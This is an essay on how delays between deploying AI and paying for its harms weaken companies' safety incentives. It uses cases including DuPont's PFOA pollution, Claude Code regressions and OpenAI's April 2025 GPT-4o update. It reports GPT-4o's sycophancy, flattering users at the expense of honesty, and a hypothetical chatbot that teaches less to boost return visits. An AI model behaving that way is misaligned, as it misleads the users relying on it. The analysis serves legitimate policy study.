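# How the delay between AI deployment and harm limits commercial incentives for safety

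## How delay weakens the commercial case for safety

Commercial incentives for AI safety are the financial reasons a company has to stop its AI systems from doing harm. Harm tends to cost the seller money because customers leave, victims sue, insurers charge more, and investors value the company less. Scholars of product safety generally accept that these pressures push companies to make their products safer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies, on the condition that the companies look ahead over a "sufficiently long time-horizon".

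Harm can occur long before it costs the company responsible any money. Feedback delay is the time between a company's decision to deploy a system and the point when the consequences cost it money. This may be a day for a chatbot that insults customers, but it was decades for asbestos and tobacco. A long delay makes the eventual cost matter less to the company today, partly because a later payment is worth less than an immediate one and partly because the people who made the decision may have left before the company has to pay.

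### Four routes from harm to cost

The most familiar route runs through customers, who stop buying a product that fails them or will only pay less for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a formal version. Several competing firms, say travel agencies, build chatbots on one supplier's language model, and now and then a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's cost per unit sold is

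$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ is the size of the penalty from the errors that remain, $n$ is the amount of safety training data and $\beta$ measures how fast extra data removes errors. More data means fewer accidents and lower costs, so the agencies have a reason to pay for it. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The model's supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides.

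This model barely accounts for time. The cost of an accident is counted in the same profit calculation as the sales that led to it, and Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophic risks. The model describes how market discipline works when feedback is almost instant.

Lawsuits are the second route. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, OpenAI faced a dozen suits by August 2026 alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. The cost of such suits depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability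 on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. In the European Union, a product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software. Regulators' fines belong to this route too, because they also come after the harm.

Insurance can bring the cost of future harm forward. An insurer takes on a possible future loss in exchange for a premium now, so a careless company might pay more every year, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurers can discourage carelessness by pricing each customer's risk individually, monitoring its conduct, or refusing to cover it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but also acknowledges the standard objection that an insured company has less reason to be careful because someone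 else will pay (economists call this moral hazard). Insurance only reduces harm where the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

Finally, investors, like insurers, can in principle react before anyone is harmed. A company's share price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so if they foresee ruinous lawsuits in ten years, the price should fall today. But investors may not react this early. *Short-Termism, the Financial Crisis, and Corporate Governance* (Dallas, 2011) describes managers, investors and analysts who concentrate on quarterly results at the expense of a firm's long-run value. This short-termism differs from ordinary discounting, the sensible practice of valuing later money somewhat below money today.

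### Where the time goes

Feedback delay has four parts: the time from deployment to harm, from harm to detection, from detection to attribution (working out whose product caused the harm), and from attribution to payment. Any one of these can be long even when the others are short.

Suppose a company sells clinics an AI system that sets the dose of a daily blood-pressure drug. In the simplest failure, it prescribes ten times the right dose, the patient collapses that evening, the clinic finds the wrong dose in its records the next morning, and the company settles within a year. The table compares this with four other ways the product could fail. The figures are invented. They are given in years, and anything under a few months is counted as zero.

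| What goes wrong | Deployment to harm | Harm to detection | Detection to attribution | Attribution to payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dose slightly too high; kidneys fail only after eight years of use | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kidney damage starts at once but causes no symptoms | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Doctors see the kidney damage at once but blame other drugs | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
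| Everyone agrees on the cause; the companies involved fight over the bill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The last four rows look identical in the seller's accounts, but they need different remedies. A routine blood test would shorten the delay when the damage causes no symptoms, but not when the kidneys are still healthy, because there is no injury to find. Records of which software set which dose would help doctors who suspect the wrong drug, but would help much less once everyone agrees on the cause and only payment is in dispute.

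AI products seem especially prone to trouble in the last two stages. Axios lists four parties that might share responsibility for an AI agent's actions: the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the business that customised and deployed it, and the user who gave it the task. Tsoy avoids this problem in the main model by assuming that only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, explaining that direct responsibility is hard to assign to the model's supplier.

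"Payment" here has to include any loss of money, such as a cancelled contract. The feedback delay for a single harm can therefore vary with how the money is lost. A clinic may drop the dosing system on suspicion alone, years before a court has enough proof to award damages.

### Three kinds of harm that escape the routes

Latent harm is damage that an exposure or event causes but that becomes visible only years later. AI use in schools might cause harm of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-backed assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that children's early use of AI systems may affect how their skills and habits develop. If a tutoring program did stunt some ability that pupils need at eighteen, a school that bought it for eight-year-olds would have renewed its licence many times before anyone could tell. Customers,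 courts and insurers could all respond to the injury once they saw it, but that would be years after the school first bought the program.

Cumulative harm consists of many small effects, none of them noticeable alone, so nobody may ever see a distinct injury. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI systems reducing people's trust in online sources, and observe that it could be difficult to hold any one company liable for such diffuse harm. No reader loses enough from one more unreliable page to sue or switch products. Insurers have no claim to pay, and investors have no event to react to. Cumulative harm is also poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little long-term research on the cumulative effects of chatbot use on people's autonomy, meaning their ability to form and act on their own judgements.

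An unprecedented catastrophe is a very large, sudden harm of a kind that has not occurred before. Askell and colleagues imagine a critical system that incorporates an AI with a faulty reward function (the score that training teaches an AI to maximise). If such an AI brought down a national power grid, detecting the failure would take minutes and tracing it to the AI perhaps weeks, so nearly all the delay comes before the event. Until then, customers have no failures to compare, insurers have no past losses from which to set a premium, and a company that assumes nothing will happen in the next five years may well be right. Afterwards, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, making it judgment-proof. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that can lose no more than it owns has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

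### When the harm arrives and whom it hits

Delay is easily confused with negative externalities, but they are separate problems. A negative externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the textbook case, since the factory and its customers both gain while the neighbours breathe the smoke. Companies have weak commercial reasons to prevent such harm even when it is immediate, because the victims are not customers who could stop buying.

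But a harm to the paying customer can also arrive too late to matter. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes companies that replace staff with AI. The savings from a hiring freeze show up in the same quarter. The cost shows up perhaps five years later, when nobody experienced remains to maintain the company's systems, and by then no one can trace the shortage cleanly to a single decision. Here the customer pays for the product and also suffers the damage, so there is no outsider in the story. The AI supplier still gets no complaint while the contract is running. (The paper argues this from incentives and does not measure how often it happens.)

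Harm to strangers can also bring consequences at once. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The person pictured need not be anyone's customer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a court could reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's software. Strangers sometimes get protection because they share a danger with customers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which threatened pedestrians and drivers alike.

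Trout sorts accidents mainly by victim and size, and argues that market forces back up the law well for small risks and for accidents that injure a product's buyers, but don't discipline companies enough for catastrophes that harm non-customers. This seems right but incomplete, because timing also affects what a remedy can achieve. A law that makes a company pay for its neighbours' injuries addresses the externality, but if the payment isn't due for thirty years, most of the delay problem remains.

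The best-known official statement on the subject combines the same two problems. Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety "when harms are diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They list this among several market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. They cite three works for the claim, none of which is about AI. *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (Baumol and Oates, 1988) sets out the theory of externalities and applies it to the environment. A 2022 article by DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim reviews the economics of tobacco regulation. Dallas's study of short-termism pays particular attention to the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

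The claim about AI is an analogy to tobacco and finance. The analogy is reasonable because tobacco injured people slowly and financial firms neglected distant losses, but none of those three works reports an AI company cutting safety spending because a harm was far off. The passage's own AI example, the creation of intimate images without consent, doesn't show the effect of delay either, because the victim suffers immediately. The difficulty in that case is that the harm falls on a third party. The AI-specific works that follow support the point about third parties, but the evidence for the point about delay comes from other industries.

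### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the case that delay limits commercial incentives has three premises.

1. Companies respond to costs that they expect within their planning horizon, and give little weight to costs beyond it.
2. Some harms from AI cost the responsible company little or nothing within that horizon.
3. Other motives, such as the values of founders and staff, do not fill the gap.

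*Conclusion:* companies that rely on commercial incentives will undersupply protection against those harms.

Here, a company undersupplies protection when it doesn't spend a further dollar on prevention even though doing so would avert more than a dollar of harm, counting everyone's losses. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the commercial incentive is weak. Premise 3 is also needed to show that companies undersupply protection, since people sometimes do things that aren't profitable.

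Evidence on premise 1 comes from the arithmetic of discounting, from research on how far ahead managers and investors look, and from cases such as DuPont's pollution with the chemical PFOA, which can help show whether the eventual penalty was large enough to have changed the decision. Evidence on premise 2 comes from the histories of asbestos and tobacco, and from what happens to claims that victims bring decades late. Premise 2 covers only some harms. Many AI failures annoy a paying customer within days, and the argument does not apply to those.

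Premise 3 is the hardest to test. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit. They say they don't find this assumption plausible, and they think other motives nearly always push towards more care. The founders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important reason for starting their companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, mention this but set it aside, because it was unclear how such values would affect which research the companies chose and because rising financial stakes might make the companies more profit-driven.

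Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one of them, or 39%, concerned better use of human feedback in training, a technique that also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Only two concerned designs that are safe from the start, one concerned small models built to show deception or other worrying behaviour, and none dealt specifically with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on those three areas. The pattern is what we would expect if premise 3 were true, but it is weak evidence because the count leaves out unpublished work and stops in mid-2024, and a shortage of papers may mean only that a field is new or difficult.

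## Failures that customers notice quickly

Many AI failures cost the company money within days, and companies tend to fix those. Users notice that something is wrong and complain or move to a rival. The company sees more people press the thumbs-down button or fewer return the next day. Engineers then look for the cause, ship a fix and check whether those figures recover. This process works well for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a programmer, because the customer paying for the agent can see when it breaks their program.

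Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such correction. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had become less capable. Engineers traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | What users saw | Shipped | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reasons less by default, to shorten waits | Less intelligent work | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
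| Bug repeatedly deletes the agent's earlier reasoning once a session has sat idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| New instruction tells the agent to keep its messages short | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The reduction in default reasoning lasted longest, although users complained soon after Anthropic made it. The company had made the change on purpose, and at first it only made the setting easier to change. The bug was much harder to find. It got past code reviews and automated tests, two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers caught it because the complaints prompted them to remove the agent's instructions line by line and run a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

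### What a quick correction needs

This process works when users can see the harm, trace it to the product and leave, and when the harm happens often enough to show up in the company's figures.

Users often miss factual errors. A programmer notices at once when code crashes, but someone who asks a chatbot when a medieval treaty was signed usually doesn't know the answer and may give a thumbs-up to the wrong date.

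A fault can be hard to trace even when everyone can see it. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article on outage data, points out that a failed prompt, a missing chat history and a stalled agent may each have a different root cause. The fault may lie with one provider or with something several providers depend on.

Companies notice frequent failures more easily because they mostly look at averages. Anthropic's three changes affected different users at different times, so the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. A failure that ruins a project for one customer in a million might never noticeably change the average, though that customer could still sue.

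Finally, commercial pressure depends on the person harmed being able to switch suppliers. A software firm can change its AI supplier in an afternoon if it has planned for that. A job applicant whose CV an AI system rejects can't, because the applicant isn't the supplier's customer.

### Buyers who leave over reliability

Outages meet all of these conditions, and some buyers left because of them in 2026. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down, according to The Decoder. The Claude API, which connects other companies' software to Anthropic's models, was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to nearly 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud providers typically manage 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same length of time.

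Lee, in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, quotes Wade Foster, chief executive of the automation company Zapier, as saying that the company often switches models, partly because of reliability. Two chief executives are a small sample, but other evidence points the same way. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) suggests that reliability may be a critical differentiator for businesses choosing a platform. According to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), OpenAI courted frustrated developers by presenting itself as the steadier choice.

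User reports give a rougher measure of the same problem. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, which tracks internet performance, counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times its usual level. Four major AI apps had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Anthropic could afford to lose some customers, though. Its revenue had tripled by late April, even as it faced what *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a revolt by some of its heaviest users. More computing capacity would have reduced the outages, but it is expensive and companies have to order it long in advance. *The great compute crunch* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather lose customers in the short term than go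 bankrupt by overestimating demand. So even when feedback is fast, a company may decide that fixing a fault would cost more than leaving it.

### How much safety competition buys

Tsoy's model gives a way to work out how much a company will spend on safety when each error costs it money. In the model, competing travel agencies run chatbots on one supplier's language model. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the language model. Each agency can add its own safety training before they all compete for travellers.

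Suppose $n$ is the total amount of safety data behind one agency's chatbot, counting whatever the supplier has already contributed. Tsoy shows that an agency that adds data of its own will stop at

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

As before, $b$ is the size of the penalty from errors and $\beta$ is how fast extra data removes them. The price of a unit of data is $\lambda$, and $A$ measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale goes up.

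Competition enters through $A$. An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain. For the industry as a whole they are only a transfer, so agencies that wanted to maximise their joint profit would use a smaller $A$ and buy less data. The ratio between the two values is

$$\frac{A}{A_{\text{industry}}} = \frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

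where $m$ is the number of agencies and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With four agencies and $\gamma = 0.5$, the ratio is 2. If $\beta = 1$, each agency's chatbot then has about 41% more safety data behind it than would be best for the industry's profit.

That is not necessarily too much for the travellers, because industry profit leaves out their losses from bad advice. Adding competitors also doesn't always make chatbots safer. Each agency earns less profit when there are more of them, and Tsoy finds that this can lower total safety spending.

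The supplier has the opposite problem. Its training data helps every agency, but it earns money only through fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. Suppose the supplier gets half of the gains through a flat subscription, and the parameter for how well its data transfers to the agencies' work is also one half. It will then collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, provided the agencies would still add some of their own. In that case the agencies make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe but the safety costs more. The chatbots can be less safe when the agencies leave all the training to the supplier.

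If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability, rather than moving it, can increase safety spending, unless it cuts profits so much that the companies have less reason to invest.

All of these results depend on $b$, which consists of reputational losses and regulatory penalties. Somebody has to notice an accident before either can happen. If travellers never discovered that the advice was wrong, $b$ would be zero and the agencies would have no reason to buy any data. The model therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that competition can produce a lot of safety against harms that buyers or regulators can observe.

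### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that closely measures its users' reactions can still miss an observable fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, trying to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Users' immediate approval had helped to produce this behaviour, which OpenAI removed in response to a wave of public complaints.

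OpenAI published two accounts within days. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

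The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

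Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got the new version liked it. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), people who had the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

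Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". But the company's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, which its competitor Anthropic had developed in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account makes the launch look less like an oversight.

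OpenAI removed the faulty update roughly five days after the first users received it. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users started complaining right away, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

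Fast feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. People liked the model in testing but hated it by the weekend. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, suggested at the time that this was "a New Coke phenomenon", Fortune reported. New Coke was a 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests but angered the public when it replaced it. One compliment from a chatbot may be pleasant in the same way as one sip of a sweeter drink. Thumbs-up ratings and complaints both reached OpenAI quickly, but the ratings measured how people felt about a single response, while the complaints were about the product as a whole.

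The complaints did not remove all of the sycophancy either, because a milder form of it annoyed fewer people. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, whose improvements in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them.

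### Engagement after the rollback

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report on how OpenAI came to depend on user reactions. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses, and engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But the number of daily users rose sharply (one person who worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump"), and engineers kept using the method in later updates.

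In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had made less agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Public complaints, which had led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic model in April, this time helped to restore one.

Pressure to grow continued through the autumn. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The announcement's goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals".

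OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that changes in October had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%. Neither report describes OpenAI removing a safeguard to reach the 5% target. But the company's leaders were following daily use closely and treated a safer model's lack of popularity as an emergency.

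### How much carries over to slow harms

In fixing fast failures, a company develops tools that could also help with slow ones. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised wider tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which it watches a change for a while before going further. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), deception or unreliability, even if users in an A/B test were happy. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

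Such tools can reveal a slow harm if it leaves some early sign and the company knows what to look for. In a month-long study of 981 people, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though they may have been worse off to begin with. An A/B test that ran for a few days could not have found this pattern. Some harms take years to appear, and no soak period could reasonably last that long.

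Withdrawing a bad version is also less useful against slow harm, because it prevents further exposure but can't undo eight years of past exposure. And it may leave the underlying cause in place. After the GPT-4o rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require more substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

Fast failures could plausibly also take staff away from slower problems. An outage brings customer complaints and falling metrics, while a harm that may appear in 2035 brings neither. Companies can reassign people when a problem is urgent. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI put more resources into sycophancy after it became a crisis, and in the December code red it paused projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks so that staff could improve ChatGPT. But Sora was not safety research, and these cases don't show fast failures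 drawing effort away from work on slow harms.

There is better evidence that a company can measure the wrong thing. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, gives the example of a chatbot that teaches people less in each session so that they have to come back more often. A company that tracked returning users would see this as an improvement. The post argues that A/B tests have probably had little effect on models so far, because each test tells the company only whether to keep or drop one update. That seems too reassuring for OpenAI, which also trained GPT-4o directly on people's choices between responses. Those choices reflect what people prefer in the moment, which can differ from what is good for them over several years.

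The technical skills carry over fairly well to slow harms, but the motive to use them there does not. In early 2025, OpenAI already had a team investigating the use of ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By November, when it was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits, it had started to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

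## What a distant penalty is worth today

A company that could prevent a slow harm has to weigh money it would spend now against money it might lose many years later. The usual way to compare the two is to work out the later sum's present value, which is what it is worth today after discounting. The discount rate is the percentage by which the company marks the sum down for each year of waiting. Since the company may never have to pay, it also multiplies by the chance that it will:

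$$V = \frac{p \times L}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

where $V$ is the expected penalty in today's money, $p$ is the probability of having to pay, $L$ is the amount, $r$ is the discount rate and $t$ is the number of years until payment.

Companies discount future bills because they can use the money in the meantime. At 12% a year, $322 million invested now grows to $1 billion in ten years, so a company that can earn 12% should treat a $1 billion bill due in ten years much like a $322 million bill due today.

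Suppose the maker of the AI dosing system described earlier is certain to owe $1 billion for damaged kidneys, so $p = 1$. The table gives the present value of that bill in millions of dollars.

| Years until payment | At 12% | At 12%, with a 5% chance each year that the company closes | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 567 | 439 | 822 |
| 10 | 322 | 193 | 676 |
| 30 | 33 | 7 | 308 |

The middle column assumes that a company pays nothing if it has closed. Each year of waiting then multiplies the penalty's present value by a further 0.95, which has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 12% to about 17.9%.

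The company can now work out whether prevention pays. The break-even probability is the chance of being made to pay above which prevention is cheaper than the expected penalty. If prevention costs $C$ today and would avoid the whole penalty, then

$$p^{*} = \frac{C\,(1+r)^{t}}{L}$$

Suppose a $10 million study would reveal the kidney damage in time to stop it. At a 12% discount rate, the study is worth buying if the chance of a $1 billion penalty is above 1.8% when the penalty is due in five years, 3.1% when it is due in ten, and 30% when it is due in thirty. If the company also has a 5% chance of closing each year, the thirty-year threshold rises to 140%, which means the company would not pay for the study even if it knew it would owe the $1 billion if it survived.

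Even a manager who cares about the company's value over the whole thirty years, and who discounts correctly, would turn down the study.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) applied the same arithmetic to a real decision by DuPont, using internal company documents that came out in lawsuits. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, known inside the company as C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills.

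DuPont learned about the dangers gradually. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, sent it a study in which rats exposed in the womb developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont monitored the babies of seven exposed workers and found similar defects in two of them. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities, and some samples contained PFOA.

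At least eleven DuPont officials met to discuss the problem on 22 May 1984, according to EWG, an environmental campaign group. Shapira and Zingales describe three options: DuPont could stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay for equipment to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without that equipment. It chose the third and more than doubled production.

*C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), the memo of the meeting, describes a less settled discussion. The group agreed, on the information it had, that long exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard, and it expected corporate image and liability to decide the matter. The costs of acting looked small for DuPont as a whole but seemed to threaten the unit that made Teflon powder. Schmid recorded no final choice and predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate the emissions in some way that did not hurt the business. The "decision"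 of 1984 is therefore partly inferred from what DuPont did afterwards.

DuPont did have some plans to reduce emissions. Its slides from the following month, *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems* (1984), include a plan to replace PFOA in one process by mid-1985, which would have kept some of it out of the water. DuPont had not decided what to do about emissions to the air. The same slides list lawsuits and bad press as potential liabilities, which is good evidence that people at DuPont were already thinking about a future penalty.

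### The 19% threshold

DuPont's managers thought that giving up PFOA would put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales value those profits at between $760 million and $1.5 billion in 1984 dollars, using a high discount rate of 17.1% because the profits are risky.

Incinerating the PFOA in the plant's exhaust was much cheaper. DuPont's engineers estimated that the equipment would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a present value of $18.8 million. Because running costs would rise with prices, they discount these costs at a real rate of 5.6%, which is the 9.8% interest rate on three-month Treasury bills minus 4.2% expected inflation.

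They compare this with the damage to people's health, which they estimate at $369 million. They count only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and leave out all environmental damage. For example, they estimate 21 extra cases of kidney cancer for each year of exposure. They value each life lost at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars and discount the total at the same 5.6%.

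The incinerator would not have prevented all of that damage, because it would have treated only exhaust from the dryers. By Schmid's figures, the plant was releasing about 16,000 pounds of PFOA a year into the air and about the same amount into the water. But the incinerator needed to prevent only about 5% of the damage to be worth $18.8 million to society.

DuPont's shareholders would bear whatever penalties the company eventually paid, not the health costs. Shapira and Zingales generously assume that executives in 1984 could foresee these penalties exactly. They discount the penalties at 9.8%, the rate on safe government debt, because they assume that the size of a legal penalty does not depend on the state of the economy. The table lists the payments in their article, in millions of dollars. The last two columns are recalculated from the amounts.

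| Year | Payment | Amount | Worth in 1984 at 9.8% | Worth in 1984 at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine from West Virginia | 0.2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | 107 | 15 | 47 |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 49 | 154 |
| 2005 | Settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 16.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury lawsuits | 670 | 31 | 184 |
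| | **Total** | **1,144** | **97** | **392** |

(DuPont also settled with a farming family, the Tennants, in 2001 for an undisclosed sum.)

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Dividing the $18.8 million cost of incineration by that total gives a break-even probability of 19%. If DuPont's managers thought the chance of having to pay was lower than that, the incinerator was a bad investment for shareholders, although it was an excellent one for society.

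The threshold applies only to the incinerator. On these figures, stopping the use of PFOA would not have been profitable even if punishment had been certain, because the $100 million penalty was far less than the profits at stake.

### Checking the arithmetic

Recalculating gives the same 19%, but several other figures in the article need correcting. Shapira and Zingales write that $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8% a year, it was worth about $46 million. The $100 million figure is correct only for the actual series of payments, and about two-thirds of it comes from the payments dated 2005.

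They also estimate what the penalties would have been worth if they had arrived sooner. Their figure for ten years sooner, $255 million, is correct. For twenty years sooner they give $746 million, but their own discount rate gives about $630–650 million, which would make the break-even probability about 3% rather than the article's 2.5%. They describe this case as one with thirteen years between action and consequences, but that is true only of the 2017 settlement. Moving every payment twenty years earlier would put the 2005 payments in 1985, a year after the meeting. If DuPont had paid the entire $1.14 billion thirteen years after the meeting, it would have been worth about $340 million.

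The list of penalties seems to count some money twice. According to BuildingGreen's *DuPont Reaches Class-Action Settlement*, DuPont agreed to pay residents $108 million, plus up to $235 million for medical monitoring if a study linked C8 to disease, for a total of up to $343 million. The $350 million in the article comes from Taft's *Settlement in Principle Announced in DuPont C-8 Personal Injury Litigation*, where it appears to cover the whole settlement, including water filters and health studies. If so, adding another $107 million is a mistake.

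DuPont had also spent little of the monitoring money. *C8 Class Action Settlement Details*, a page by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, lawyers for the residents, explains that DuPont has to provide the $235 million only "if necessary", and only for testing. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that DuPont had spent about $860,000 on tests over two and a half years, while the lawyer overseeing the programme had received nearly $15 million. If we count the settlement once and include only the monitoring money spent by 2017, the penalties were worth about $49 million in 1984.

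The incinerator's present value cost of $18.8 million is also a little too high, because it includes the cost of running the incinerator forever. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. If the incinerator had run only until then, the present value of its cost would have been about $15.2 million.

The interest rate matters more than any of these corrections. American interest rates were very high in 1984, and a rate of 9.8% reduces the present value of a payment due in 33 years by a factor of about 22, while a rate of 4% reduces it by a factor of less than four. The next table shows how the break-even probability changes, with dollar amounts again in millions of 1984 dollars. Every row after the first assumes that the incinerator runs until 2013.

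| Assumptions | Penalties | Incinerator | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 18.8 | 19% |
| Published penalties, incinerator runs until 2013 | 97 | 15.2 | 16% |
| Settlement counted once, only monitoring money spent | 49 | 15.2 | 31% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate of 13.5% | 43 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Rate of 4%, with 2% inflation | 392 | 22.8 | 6% |
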